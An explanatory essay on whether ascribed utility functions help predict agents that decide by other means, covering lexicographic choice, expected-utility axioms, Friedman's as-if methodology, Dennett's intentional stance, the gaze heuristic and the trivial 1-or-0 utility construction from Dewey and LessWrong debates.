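# Is an agent's utility function useful for predicting it when the agent does not use it to decide?

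## What does it mean to have a utility function without using it?

A utility function assigns a number to each alternative an agent might choose, with higher numbers for the alternatives it prefers. Economists and philosophers use such functions to describe people, firms and other agents, often while granting that the agents do not calculate utilities. If an agent chooses in some other way, does a utility function still help an observer predict or model it?

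*A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) describes a buyer on a used car lot. She states her maximum price, then asks whether any cars have a manual transmission, whether any of those are sports cars, and whether any of those are Italian. She drives away in a red Alfa Romeo. At each step she discards the cars that lack the property, unless all the remaining cars lack it. She doesn't add up scores for the cars, and a car discarded for lacking one property can't make up for it with properties later on her list.

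An observer could still predict her choices with numbers. Suppose he gives every car 8 points if it is within her price, 4 if it has a manual transmission, 2 if it is a sports car and 1 if it is Italian. An affordable car with none of the other properties scores 8 and beats an overpriced Italian sports car with a manual transmission, which scores 7. Each property is worth more points than all the later ones combined, so the cars with the most points are always the ones left after her questions. The points are an ascribed utility function, which the observer assigns to her from her behaviour, whether or not she computes it. Mandler and colleagues prove that anyone who chooses by such an ordered list chooses as if ranking the options.

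### From a ranking to numbers

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, explain "as if ranking" with an imagined questionnaire. For every pair of alternatives, the agent answers that it prefers the first, prefers the second, or finds them equally desirable. The answers form a preference relation if they are complete, meaning every pair has an answer, and transitive. Transitive means that if the agent finds x at least as desirable as y, and y at least as desirable as z, it also finds x at least as desirable as z. The answers record only the order of the alternatives, so someone who loves one alternative and hates another gives the same answer as someone who slightly prefers the first.

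Ordinary ways of forming an opinion can break either condition. A parent who prefers one option to another only when all her children do cannot rank the options when they disagree, so her preferences are incomplete. An agent who follows the majority of three criteria can have cyclic preferences. If the criteria rank three alternatives a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two to one.

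A preference relation describes an agent's attitude, but an observer usually has only its behaviour to go on. A choice function describes that behaviour by specifying what the agent picks from each set of options it might face. Any strict ranking of the options produces a choice function, since the agent takes the highest-ranked option available. But only some choice functions fit a ranking. With three options there are 24 choice functions (three possible picks from the full set, and two from each of the three pairs), and Osborne and Rubinstein point out that only six fit a ranking.

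*Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998) calls the test for a fit the consistency condition. An agent passes if, whenever it picks an item from a large set, it also picks that item from any smaller set that contains it. If there are finitely many alternatives and the agent passes, the observer can recover the whole ranking by noting what the agent picks from the full set, removing that item, noting the next pick, and so on. A fit requires the agent's pick to be the single best option under the ranking. If a tie for best were enough, the observer could fit any behaviour by declaring the agent indifferent between all the options.

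A utility function u represents an agent's preference ranking if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the agent finds x at least as desirable as y. If there are finitely many alternatives, such a function always exists, because we can construct one by assigning 1 to the least preferred alternatives, removing them, assigning 2 to the least preferred of those left, and continuing until none remain. For example, if an agent prefers a to both b and c, regards b and c as equally desirable, and prefers both to d, then d gets 1, b and c get 2, and a gets 3.

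Osborne and Rubinstein represent the same ranking with 5 for a, −1 for b and c, and −17 for d. An observer who uses their numbers makes the same predictions as one who uses 3, 2, 2 and 1. Both predict that the agent will take b when offered b and d, and a when offered a and c. Neither can predict its choice between b and c. The predictions match because they depend only on which available option has the highest number, and changing the numbers doesn't affect that if it keeps their order. The drop from −1 to −17 therefore doesn't measure how much the agent dislikes d.

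A ranking of infinitely many alternatives may have no utility function. The standard example is the ranking of the points of a square by their first coordinate, with the second used only to break ties.

### Gambles and expected utility

Order alone stops being enough once the agent faces risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an example about a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry and unencumbered is best for her, being dry with an umbrella to carry comes next, and getting wet is worst. The expected utility of an action is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Here are two sets of numbers that agree on the order of the outcomes:

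| Utilities | Action | If it rains (0.6) | If it stays dry (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First set | Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second set | Take umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second set | Leave umbrella | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

She takes the umbrella under the first set of numbers and leaves it under the second. An observer therefore cannot predict her choice from her ranking of the three outcomes alone. He also needs to know how strongly she prefers one outcome to another.

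John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how an agent's preferences between lotteries, which yield various prizes with known probabilities, can supply those distances. Their theorem rests on four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The third, continuity, means that if the agent ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to the agent as getting B for certain. The fourth, independence, means that if the agent finds B at least as good as A, it also finds a mix of B and any third lottery at least as good as a mix of A and that lottery in the same proportions.

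An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, and an agent that maximises expected utility satisfies all four. If a lottery L gives outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

and the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high.

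The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how an observer can measure someone's utilities from her preferences. Suppose she prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. The observer looks for the lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam that she finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4. The observer chooses the zero point and the size of the unit, as with a temperature scale, and her preferences then determine every other number. Any two utility functions that represent the same preferences in this way therefore satisfy u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero.

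That uniqueness assumes that the observer knows the agent's preferences over a very large set of lotteries. A few observed choices are consistent with a range of utility functions. In the example in Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work, an agent values no ice cream at 0, vanilla at 5 and chocolate at 8. It prefers vanilla for certain to a 50% chance of chocolate, and a 70% chance of chocolate to vanilla for certain. Any value for chocolate between about 7.2 and 10 would fit those two choices equally well. The fit also doesn't depend on what happens inside the agent, which Arbital adds may represent no utility function at all.

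Real choices seldom come with stated probabilities. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a related theorem for agents who have to estimate the probabilities themselves. If an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, an observer can derive from those preferences both a utility function and a set of probabilities that represent the agent's beliefs, even if the agent used neither to decide.

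### How closely the function matches the agent

Saying that an agent "has" a utility function can mean different things about how the agent works. In the most literal case, the agent computes utilities and acts on them. Rubinstein describes what this requires in his account of the "rational man", who asks what is feasible, what is desirable and which feasible alternative is best. He must know all his options, have a complete ordering over them, calculate which is best without error, and respond in the same way to logically equivalent descriptions of them. For such an agent, the utility function is part of the decision rule, the procedure by which the agent chooses.

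Other agents, such as the car buyer, follow a different decision rule whose choices happen to fit a utility function. Rubinstein gives the example of a consumer who always spends a fixed share α of her income on one good and the rest on a second good, whatever the prices. If she earns 100, spends 30% on bread and finds bread at 5 a loaf, she buys six loaves. She may have picked up the habit from her parents, yet her purchases are exactly those of someone who maximises x₁^α · x₂^(1−α), where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the two goods. This is because the quantities that maximise this product within her budget always split her spending in the proportions α and 1 − α. An observer who knows her income and the prices will therefore make the same predictions with either description.

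Other agents make choices that fit a utility function only roughly, or not at all. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-to-right scale. From five candidates, he picks the third. If the two leftmost drop out, he picks the fourth, even though the third is still available. No ranking can place the third candidate both above and below the fourth, so no utility function over candidates reproduces his choices. An observer who knows his rule can still predict every vote.

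When Osborne and Rubinstein put the imagined questionnaire to real people, the answers fit a utility function only roughly. Visitors to a website compared nine holiday packages in pairs, answering 36 questions in all. Of about 1,300 sets of answers, only 15% contained no violation of transitivity. But the median respondent was inconsistent on only six of the 84 possible sets of three packages, so most of the typical respondent's answers were consistent with one another. The questionnaire was also long and tiring, and Osborne and Rubinstein present it as a setting in which most people make mistakes, so the 15% is a poor guide to how often everyday choices fit a ranking.

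An agent can also fit one kind of utility function but not a more demanding kind. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in the early 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many also prefer a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 tickets pay $2,400, where all the other tickets pay nothing. If these people maximised expected utility, the first preference would mean that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second would mean that it is smaller, so no assignment of utilities to the prizes fits both choices. These people may still rank sums of money, and even whole lotteries, consistently, but their choices violate the independence axiom, which the expected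 utility formula requires.

### Deciding, predicting and explaining

People also use utility functions for different purposes, and a function can work well for one and badly for another. An agent can use one to decide, by calculating the expected utility of each action and choosing the action with the highest. An observer can use one to predict what the agent will do. A psychologist or philosopher can use one to explain a choice, by claiming that something in the agent corresponds to the utilities and causes the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes nearly the same distinctions, treating expected utility as a theory of how people should decide, a theory of how they do decide, and a predictive theory that may get their choices right even if it gets their psychology wrong.

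The consumer with fixed budget shares does not need the product formula to shop. The formula predicts her purchases without error, but it is false as an explanation of them, because she buys out of a habit of spending fixed shares of her income. Economists have long argued that prediction is enough, an argument commonly associated with Milton Friedman. They want to know what people buy, and for that purpose they can describe people as acting as if they maximised utility.

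An ascribed utility function is useful for prediction if it predicts an agent's choices more accurately than a rival description, takes less work to find and apply, or covers a wider range of situations. Getting the choices right is not enough, because the rival may get them right too. The rival will often be the agent's own decision rule, if the observer knows it, or a plain ranking without numbers.

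By this standard, the points on the car lot have been of little use so far. They predict the same purchases as the buyer's list of questions, and the observer had to know the list before he could work out the points. They are most likely to help with choices the list doesn't cover, such as gambles, because he can calculate an expected utility from points but not from a list of questions. Suppose a dealer offers the buyer a choice between a car worth 12 points for certain and a coin toss between one worth 15 and one worth 8. The coin toss has an expected value of 11.5, so the observer predicts that she takes the sure car. But if he squares all the points, his predictions about choices between cars stay the same, while the sure car is now worth 144 and the coin toss 144.5, so he predicts that she tosses the coin. Everything she has done on the lot fits both sets of numbers equally well. To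 predict her choice here, he would first have to see her choose between other gambles, and those choices would have to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms at least approximately.

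## Why might a function the agent never consults still help an observer?

The observer on the car lot gained little from his points because he already knew the buyer's list of questions. Often an observer doesn't know how an agent decides, but he may know what it wants, or what happens to agents like it that choose badly. There are three arguments that this can be enough to predict the agent. The first is that practice and competition push agents towards the best available action. The second is that few of the things an agent could do would achieve its aim. The third is that aims survive changes that make old habits useless.

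### Practice and competition

In his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics", the economist Milton Friedman suggested predicting an expert billiards player's shots by treating him as if he knew the formulas for the balls' best paths, judged every angle accurately by eye, calculated instantly and hit the balls accordingly. Friedman didn't believe that players do this, but he expected the predictions to work because a player who couldn't get essentially the same results some other way wouldn't be an expert. A later book about the essay, also called *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, describes it as the most cited and most controversial work on economic method of the twentieth century.

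Suppose a player has to bounce the cue ball off a cushion to hit another ball. The cue ball is 2 feet from the cushion, and the other ball is 1 foot from the cushion and 3 feet further along it. If we ignore spin, a ball leaves the cushion at the angle at which it arrived, so the cue ball has to hit the cushion 2 feet along from where it started. An observer who works this out can predict where an expert will aim without knowing how the expert decides. His predictions will be less accurate for a beginner, who is trying to hit the same ball but often misses.

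Friedman applied the same reasoning to firms. Economists predict a firm's behaviour as if it knew its costs and the demand for its product, and expanded output until one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. Business people may say they do something simpler, such as charging their average cost. Friedman thought this description was about as informative as a billiards player saying he just figures out where to hit the ball. A firm may act from habit or even by chance, but it will prosper and expand if its actions happen to be close to those that maximise its returns. Otherwise, it will lose money and need outside funds to survive. The firms that remain should therefore behave roughly like maximisers, whatever their managers think they are doing.

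Treating buyers as maximisers also lets an observer predict how they will respond to prices. Rubinstein's consumer, for example, always spends 30% of her income of 100 on bread, so she buys six loaves at 5 each. The product formula that fits her purchases predicts that she will buy five loaves if the price rises to 6 and three if it rises to 10, still spending 70 on the other good. The observer can make these predictions before any shop has charged those prices, and one shopping trip could prove them wrong.

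If the observer doesn't know her habit, he has to find the right function, and her purchases at a single price won't identify it. Suppose the other good is cheese, also priced at 5, and she buys 14 pieces with her six loaves. She would buy the same basket if she wanted bread and cheese only in that ratio. But then, if the price of bread rose to 6, she would cut back on both, to about 5.7 loaves and 13.2 pieces of cheese. Both functions fit the original basket and describe a maximiser, but they give different predictions. The observer of a billiards player or a firm has an easier job because he knows in advance what counts as success. For example, he knows that a firm needs money without having to infer it from the firm's choices.

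Friedman argued that unrealistic assumptions don't in themselves count against a theory. He compared economic theories to the formula for the distance an object falls in a vacuum, s = ½gt², where g is about 32 feet per second per second. According to the formula, a ball dropped from a 64-foot roof lands after two seconds. A compact ball lands at very nearly that time despite the air, but a feather takes far longer. The air pressure is the same for both, so we couldn't have learned from measuring it that the formula works for the ball and fails for the feather. We have to compare the formula's predictions with actual falls. Friedman added that a theory's accuracy should be judged against that of its rivals, and that a more accurate theory may not be worth the extra effort.

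Friedman's own example of cigarette makers shows that the same assumption can work for one question and fail for another. He expected that an economist could predict the effect of a cigarette tax on retail prices fairly well by treating the makers as perfect competitors, meaning firms too small to influence the market price. But that assumption would have wrongly predicted how much they produced during the Second World War. The US government had capped prices while the makers' costs were presumably rising, so perfect competitors would have produced less. The makers produced substantially more. Friedman attributed this to each maker's desire to protect its brand and market share, and to a tax on excess profits that shifted much of the cost of doing so to the government.

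The argument therefore works only if agents get enough practice, or face enough competition, to end up near the best action. The observer must also know what "best" means for them and be able to calculate it. Billiards players take thousands of shots and see each result within seconds, but people choose a career or a house only a few times and may never find out how the alternatives would have turned out.

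Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, doubt that competition favours agents whose choices satisfy the axioms of utility theory. They cite experiments, one co-authored by Berg, in which people who violated expected utility theory earned more than people who obeyed it. They also cite a study of investors' portfolios in which dividing money equally between the available assets gave higher returns at lower risk than following a standard model of optimal investment.

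Friedman argued that competition among firms favours high returns, and an investor who earns more by dividing her money equally is closer to the maximum than one who follows the model and earns less. These findings therefore count less against his claim than they may seem to. But they are a problem for an observer who used the model to calculate the best portfolio and predicted that successful investors would hold it. He would have been wrong about those who divided their money equally, because he was wrong about which portfolio was best.

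Friedman put more weight on the theory's record than on competition. He wrote that economists had applied the assumption that firms maximise returns to countless problems, and that evidence had repeatedly failed to contradict its predictions, though he admitted that this was very hard to document. Rubinstein doubts that economic models reliably produce correct links between measurable quantities, so he thinks economists should care whether their assumptions are plausible. But he conceded in 1998 that it was difficult to name any economic work that did not assume fully rational agents and had produced results as rich as those of the standard models.

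### Knowing what an agent is after

An observer who can't assume that an agent acts almost perfectly can still ask which actions would achieve its aim at all. A visitor who leaves a railway station and passes ten junctions, with three ways on from each, could take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. If the observer knows that she wants to reach the museum, and only 20 of the routes end there, he can ignore the other 59,029.

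The utility function behind this prediction has only two values, 1 for routes that end at the museum and 0 for all others. He can't tell from it which of the 20 routes she will take. For that, he would need to know more about her preferences, such as whether she likes short routes or quiet ones. He also has to know what she believes. If she thinks the museum is still in the building it left last year, she will go there instead.

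Participants in an online debate about utility functions disagreed about how far this argument extends. One said that we are interested in people's motives because motives help us understand their behaviour, and that utility functions are worth knowing for the same reason. Another agreed about people, because they can do so many different things that an observer needs a quick way to rule most of them out. But he denied that the same is true of a thermostat, because it can do only a few things and an observer who knows how it was programmed doesn't need to consider all the ways it might keep a room warm.

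Ascribing an aim to a thermostat can even make predictions about it worse. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when the room cools to 19°C and off when it warms to 21°C. An observer who assumes it aims to keep the room as close as possible to 20°C would expect the heating to be on at 19.5°C. But if the room is cooling from 21°C, the heating stays off until the room reaches 19°C. The observer could repair the utility function by adding a penalty for switching the heating on or off. To set that penalty correctly, however, he would need to know the two switching temperatures, which would let him predict the thermostat without the function.

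How much the function helps depends on how uncertain the observer is after using everything else he knows, rather than directly on the number of possible actions. A chess player may have only two legal moves, and the observer may still need to know that she wants to win to predict which one she will make. A player piano can produce an enormous number of tunes, but anyone who has read its paper roll can predict every note without giving the piano an aim. The thermostat's critic could predict it without giving it an aim because he knew its program. Someone who found the same device on a wall, and knew only that it was there to keep the room comfortable, would learn something about its behavior from that purpose.

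The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this contrast part of a general account of prediction. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or, taking what Dennett calls the design stance, from its program. Both would take far too long during a game. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then look for its best move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. He was willing to apply the stance even to a thermostat, though a thermostat's design is so easy to understand that the stance saves the observer almost no work.

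Predicting people from their beliefs and desires can save an observer a great deal of calculation. Dennett imagines a contest between a human and a Martian who can predict everything from physics. They overhear a woman on the telephone and learn from her side of the conversation that her husband will be home within the hour, bringing his boss and a bottle of wine to dinner. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian has to calculate the movements of an immense number of particles to make the same prediction. If he doesn't know about beliefs and desires, the human's success will look miraculous to him.

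The intentional stance depends on the agent being reasonably rational. If a fault in the chess program makes it give away its queen whenever a certain position comes up, an opponent who expects it to play its best move will predict the wrong move each time. To predict the blunder, he has to know about the program. If the computer is much better at chess than he is, he can't find its best moves, so he can predict that it will win but not how.

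Most of these predictions don't need precise utilities. An observer who hears the telephone call can predict that the husband will bring wine without knowing exactly how much he values wine, punctuality or his boss's opinion. Dennett's argument therefore supports ascribing aims more than it supports ascribing detailed utility functions. It also leaves open how much an observer's predictions must improve before the aim is worth assuming, a question that formal measures of goal-directedness are meant to answer.

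### When the usual road closes

A rule that has predicted an agent perfectly may be no help when circumstances change. Suppose a commuter leaves home at 8.00 every weekday, has to be at work by 9.00, and has driven over the same bridge on each of the last 200 working days. An observer who predicts that she will take the bridge has been right every time without knowing why she takes it. If the bridge closes, he can't use his rule to predict what she will do instead, but he can still make a prediction if he knows that she wants to arrive on time.

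| Route | Journey time | Toll | Arrival if she leaves at 8.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge (now closed) | 40 minutes | None | 8.40 |
| Motorway | 45 minutes | £3 | 8.45 |
| Country lanes | 55 minutes | None | 8.55 |
| Bus | 80 minutes | None | 9.20 |

The bus fits her aim only if she leaves earlier. If floods closed the motorway and the lanes as well, and she heard the night before, the observer could predict that she would leave home by 7.40 and take the bus. She did neither on any of her 200 journeys over the bridge.

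Knowing that she aims to arrive on time doesn't help him predict whether she will take the motorway or the lanes, because both get her there before 9.00. The motorway saves ten minutes and costs £3, so he needs to know whether ten minutes are worth £3 to her. His long record of her journeys doesn't show this, because none of them required her to trade time against money. The bridge was the fastest route and free, so she would have taken it every day whether she valued ten minutes at £1 or at £20.

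The prediction also depends on whether she has heard about the closure. If she hasn't, she will drive to the bridge as usual and turn round at the barrier. The observer needs to know her beliefs as well as her aim, as he did with the visitor looking for the museum.

"Take the bridge" was only the observer's summary of what he had seen her do. Her full decision rule presumably also covers closed roads, such as by following the directions on her phone. If he knows that rule, he may predict her better from it than from her aim. For example, if her phone is set to avoid tolls, it will send her down the lanes, and she may follow it without thinking, even if she would gladly have paid £3 to save ten minutes. Her aim is the better guide when he knows what she wants but not what she does when her routine fails.

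All this assumes that her aim stays the same when the road closes. In the online debate, the defender of utility functions claimed that dividing an agent into a utility function and beliefs shows which part of it is fixed and which part its surroundings can change. His critic replied that a person's surroundings change both, and asked whether anyone's utility function is the same as it was ten or twenty years ago. But predicting the commuter only requires her aim to stay the same when her route changes. She will probably still want to be at work by nine during a week of bridge repairs. If her employer responds to the closure by telling everyone to work from home, she will no longer have that aim, and the prediction will fail.

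It isn't always obvious which part of an agent has changed. Suppose a trainer prods a dog whenever it barks, and the dog stops barking. The dog may dislike pain as much as before and now believe that barking causes it. Or the prodding may have weakened the connection in its brain between hearing a stranger and barking, with no separate belief or desire involved. Both explanations fit the dog's silence, but they lead to different predictions if the dog can see that the trainer has left and has learned that nobody else prods it. An observer who accepts the first explanation would expect the dog to bark at the next stranger, while one who accepts the second would expect it to stay quiet, at least for a while. New circumstances can therefore show whether the observer was right to ascribe an aim to the agent, and they are also where knowing the aim can help predict what the agent does.

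Rubinstein points out that saying someone picks the best available option predicts nothing about a single decision, since an observer can explain any pick by saying she considered it best. To predict the commuter's next choice, the observer has to assume that closing the bridge hasn't changed how she ranks the other routes. For the voter who always picks the median candidate, the same assumption would fail when a candidate dropped out, because that can change which candidate is the median.

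### Fitting choices and predicting them

Berg and Gigerenzer object that economists often claim success for utility functions that merely fit choices people have already made. Adding an adjustable number to a function usually improves its best fit to a fixed set of choices and never worsens it. Setting the numbers first and then predicting new choices is a harder test. Their example is cumulative prospect theory, a modification of expected utility theory with five adjustable numbers. When researchers picked the numbers to fit the choices that most people made in one set of gambles, the theory matched 99% of those choices. With numbers taken from an earlier study, it predicted only 75% of majority choices.

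Berg and Gigerenzer make a similar complaint about utility functions that include concern for other people's earnings. Economists often study this concern with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Many people refuse low offers, even though accepting would leave them with more money. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people care about how their share compares with others'. Berg and Gigerenzer call this explanation barely more than circular, because the economist infers from a refusal that the player cares about the difference, and then explains the refusal by saying that she cares about it.

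A simplified version of the function shows how it can predict choices it wasn't fitted to. Suppose a player's utility is her own share minus *a* times the amount by which she falls behind. If the other player offers her 2 out of 10, accepting gives her 2 − 6*a* and refusing gives her 0, so she refuses if *a* is more than 1/3. If she accepts an offer of 3, then 3 − 4*a* must be at least 0, so *a* is no more than 3/4. So far, the economist has only fitted the function to two choices, but the same range of values can be applied to a game with 100 at stake. There, she accepts an offer of *s* if *s* − *a*(100 − 2*s*) is at least 0. With *a* between 1/3 and 3/4, she should refuse any offer below 20 and accept any above 30.

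That is a real prediction, and it could easily be false, since someone who refuses 2 might accept 15. If she accepts 15, the economist can save the function by choosing a lower value of a for larger sums, but then he is again fitting the function to her choices. The economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked, whom Berg and Gigerenzer quote, accuse Fehr and Schmidt of using inconsistent values for different sets of data.

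Berg and Gigerenzer also object that as-if models misdescribe how people decide, and argue that this leads to bad predictions. Their example is a baseball player catching a high ball. Following Friedman's treatment of billiards, an observer might suppose that she catches it as if she calculated its path from its starting position, speed, spin and the wind, then ran to where it would land.

Players seem to use a much simpler method, which Berg and Gigerenzer call the gaze heuristic. The player waits until the ball is high in the air, fixes her eyes on it, and runs so that the angle of her gaze stays nearly constant. When the ball is at height h above eye level and her gaze is at an angle θ above the horizontal, her horizontal distance from the ball is h/tan θ. At 45 degrees, this distance equals the ball's height, so she is 20 metres away when the ball is 20 metres up, 5 metres away when it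 is 5 metres up, and underneath it when it comes down to her. She doesn't need to calculate anything, and a wide range of angles will work. At 60 degrees, for example, she would be closer to the ball throughout but would still end up in the right place.

Under both accounts she catches the ball, but the path she takes differs. If she calculates where the ball will land, she should run straight there and wait. If she keeps the angle constant, she may have to back away and then run in, arriving at about the same time as the ball. Berg and Gigerenzer report that players often do run back and then in. They add that experts find it very difficult to point to where a ball will land, which a player who had calculated the spot should be able to do.

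The accounts also lead to different advice and predictions. A coach who believed that players calculate where the ball will land might put a screen in the outfield to show them its speed and spin. The gaze rule suggests that they need good eyesight, fast legs and the patience to let the ball rise. If players use the gaze rule, hiding the ball halfway through its flight should spoil the catch, whereas a player who had already calculated the landing place could keep running towards it.

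An as-if economist can accept all of this. His assumption worked for predicting whether a good player would catch the ball but failed for predicting how she would run, so by Friedman's own test he should replace it if he wants to predict her path. Friedman complained that his critics pointed to unrealistic assumptions without showing that another theory predicted better. Berg and Gigerenzer have a theory that does predict a fielder's path better, and Friedman had no objection to replacing an as-if story with a description of the mechanism for that reason. In another example, he predicted where leaves grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get. He thought it better to say that sunlight makes leaves grow, because that explanation belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests.

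This reply would be too easy if the economist could decide afterwards which predictions count. Friedman held that a theory should be tested only against the phenomena it is designed to explain, so a defender could claim after every failure that the theory was never meant to cover that case. The economist therefore has to say beforehand what the theory covers. Friedman also considered a statement of where a theory works an essential part of it.

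The economist might instead change what the player maximises, for example by giving her more utility the less her angle of gaze changes. This function would predict her path correctly, but he could write it down only because someone had already discovered the gaze rule. It would therefore be no more useful than the points for the red Alfa Romeo.

His argument that the gaze rule covers very little is more convincing. The rule predicts how a fielder will run once she has decided to make the catch. Sometimes she does better to let the ball drop, such as when it is drifting foul and a catch would allow a runner on third base to score the winning run. An observer can't predict from the gaze rule alone whether she will go for the catch, but he can make a good guess if he also knows the score, where the runners are, and that she wants to win the game.

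## If any behaviour can be given a utility function, does giving one predict anything?

An economist who knows the gaze rule can write a utility function that rewards a fielder for following it. He could do the same for any rule by giving the highest utility to the actions that follow it. If this always works, saying that an agent maximises utility may not exclude any behaviour.

### Utility 1 for whatever the agent does

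Suppose that at each step an agent takes an action and then observes something. Its history is the full record of its actions and observations so far. If it never chooses at random, it always takes the same action after the same history, so we can describe its behaviour with a function A that takes a history h and returns the action A(h).

Now we can define a utility function over complete histories, from the first step to the last:

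U = 1 if every action in the history is the one that A returns for the steps before it

U = 0 otherwise

An agent that maximises U behaves exactly as A describes. If its first action differs from A's, U is 0 whatever it does later, because the history will always contain that action. If it takes A's action and keeps following A, U is 1 whatever it observes. A's action is therefore the only best one, regardless of what the agent expects to observe. The same argument applies to each later step, since the earlier actions will have matched A's.

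In *Learning What to Value*, a paper about giving goals to artificial agents, Dewey (2011) used this construction to show that observation-utility maximisers, or O-maximisers, have no characteristic behaviour. O-maximisers choose the actions with the highest expected utility over their histories. Dewey had shown that agents that maximise a reward signal do have a characteristic behaviour, but any agent can be written as an O-maximiser, so no behaviour distinguishes O-maximisers from other agents.

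The construction works less well for an agent that chooses at random. If the agent turns left or right on the toss of a coin, the observer can give both turns a utility of 1. Either turn then maximises utility, but the observer can't work out from the function that the agent turns left half the time.

### An agent that goes in circles

Plinthist, writing on the online forum LessWrong, applied the same idea to an agent that goes from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Suppose these are rooms, and at each step the agent can stay or go to either of the others. No utility function over the three rooms fits this cycle, because each room would need a higher number than the one before it. An agent that only wanted to be in the best room would go there and stay.

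Plinthist's function ranks sequences of moves instead of rooms. It prefers sequences in which the agent always goes from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. In the 1-or-0 version, an agent that has gone from A to B to C keeps its utility at 1 by going to A next. Staying in C or going back to B reduces its utility to 0.

Suppose an observer has seen only the three moves from A to B to C to A, and wants to predict the fourth. To write the utility function, he has to decide which move gets a 1 after that history, so he has to predict the fourth move first. He will probably guess B, because the agent went there from A last time, but he could have made that guess without a utility function.

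The agent could make its next five moves in 3⁵ = 243 ways. For each sequence, there is a 1-or-0 utility function that fits everything the observer has seen and makes that sequence the single best choice. The observer can therefore say that the agent maximised utility whatever it does next.

### What does the wrapper add?

LessWrong members had argued about this construction in 2010. Kaj Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, accepted that an "insanely complex" utility function could in principle model a person's preferences. But he wrote that there are infinitely many ways to model them, and that we should ask which is most useful and least likely to mislead us.

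One alternative he described was decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. A person's attention moves between the possible payoffs, her preference for each option rises or falls as she considers them, and she takes the first option for which her preference reaches a threshold. Suppose one event has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. With option A, she wins 200 on the first event and loses 200 on the second. With option B, she loses 500 on the first and wins 500 on the second. The expected payoffs are 40 and −100, so someone who maximises the expected payoff always takes A. Under decision field theory, a person may sometimes take B because her attention happened to dwell on the second event. The theory also predicts that she will take longer over important decisions, because she sets a higher threshold for them.

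A commenter replied that a utility function needn't be complex, because any program that predicts an agent's actions can be turned into a utility model that makes the same predictions. A wrapper runs the program, assigns 1 to the action it predicts and 0 to every other available action, and outputs the action with the highest number. If the shortest program that predicts the agent has 1,000 lines, the wrapper might add another 20, and it would add the same 20 for a much more complicated agent. The commenter concluded that a utility model need only be slightly longer than the shortest model of any kind.

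His main critic answered that such a wrapper compresses nothing. He compared it to a new file format that stores the same information as an old one, takes up a few more bytes and has no advantages. Another critic called the construction circular, since the observer can assign the 1 only after he knows what the agent will do. The defender replied that he was wrapping a model of the agent, and a model can produce its prediction before the agent acts.

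He was right about that, since a wrapped weather forecast would still be a forecast. But the original program makes the whole prediction, and the wrapper then labels it. The critic who had complained of circularity compared the utility function to a hamburger stuck on a car. The car still runs, but the hamburger isn't what makes it a car.

For the commuter from the previous section, the wrapper adds no predictions to the rule it wraps. Her observer's original rule was that she takes the bridge. If he wraps this rule, the bridge gets a utility of 1 and the motorway, the lanes and the bus each get 0. When the bridge closes, the three remaining routes are tied at 0, so he can predict her choice no better than he could with the rule alone. Knowing that she wanted to arrive by nine let him rule out the bus at her usual departure time, but the wrapper doesn't, because its utilities depend only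 on which action he expected.

The one benefit the defender claimed was that utility models give all agents a common form, so an observer can apply general theorems to them or compare a person with a machine. When Sotala asked for an example where wrapping a model gave a benefit that wasn't otherwise available, the defender repeated this general claim. But comparing two wrapped functions shows only where the two agents act differently. Suppose one commuter takes a toll road and another takes a free one. Each commuter's function assigns 1 to her own route and 0 to the other's, and these numbers don't show which of them cares more about money.

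The critic also asked how a utility function could represent an indecisive agent, one that looks for more information or wonders whether any of its options is acceptable. The defender said that an observer could just give those behaviours high utility. Another participant gave the better answer that an agent with ordinary goals may have good reason to delay. Suppose it can take 10 now or gamble on an equal chance of 18 or nothing, worth 9 on average. If it can find out in advance how the gamble would turn out, it will get 18 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 14. A maximiser will therefore give up as much as 4 to find out, but not 5.

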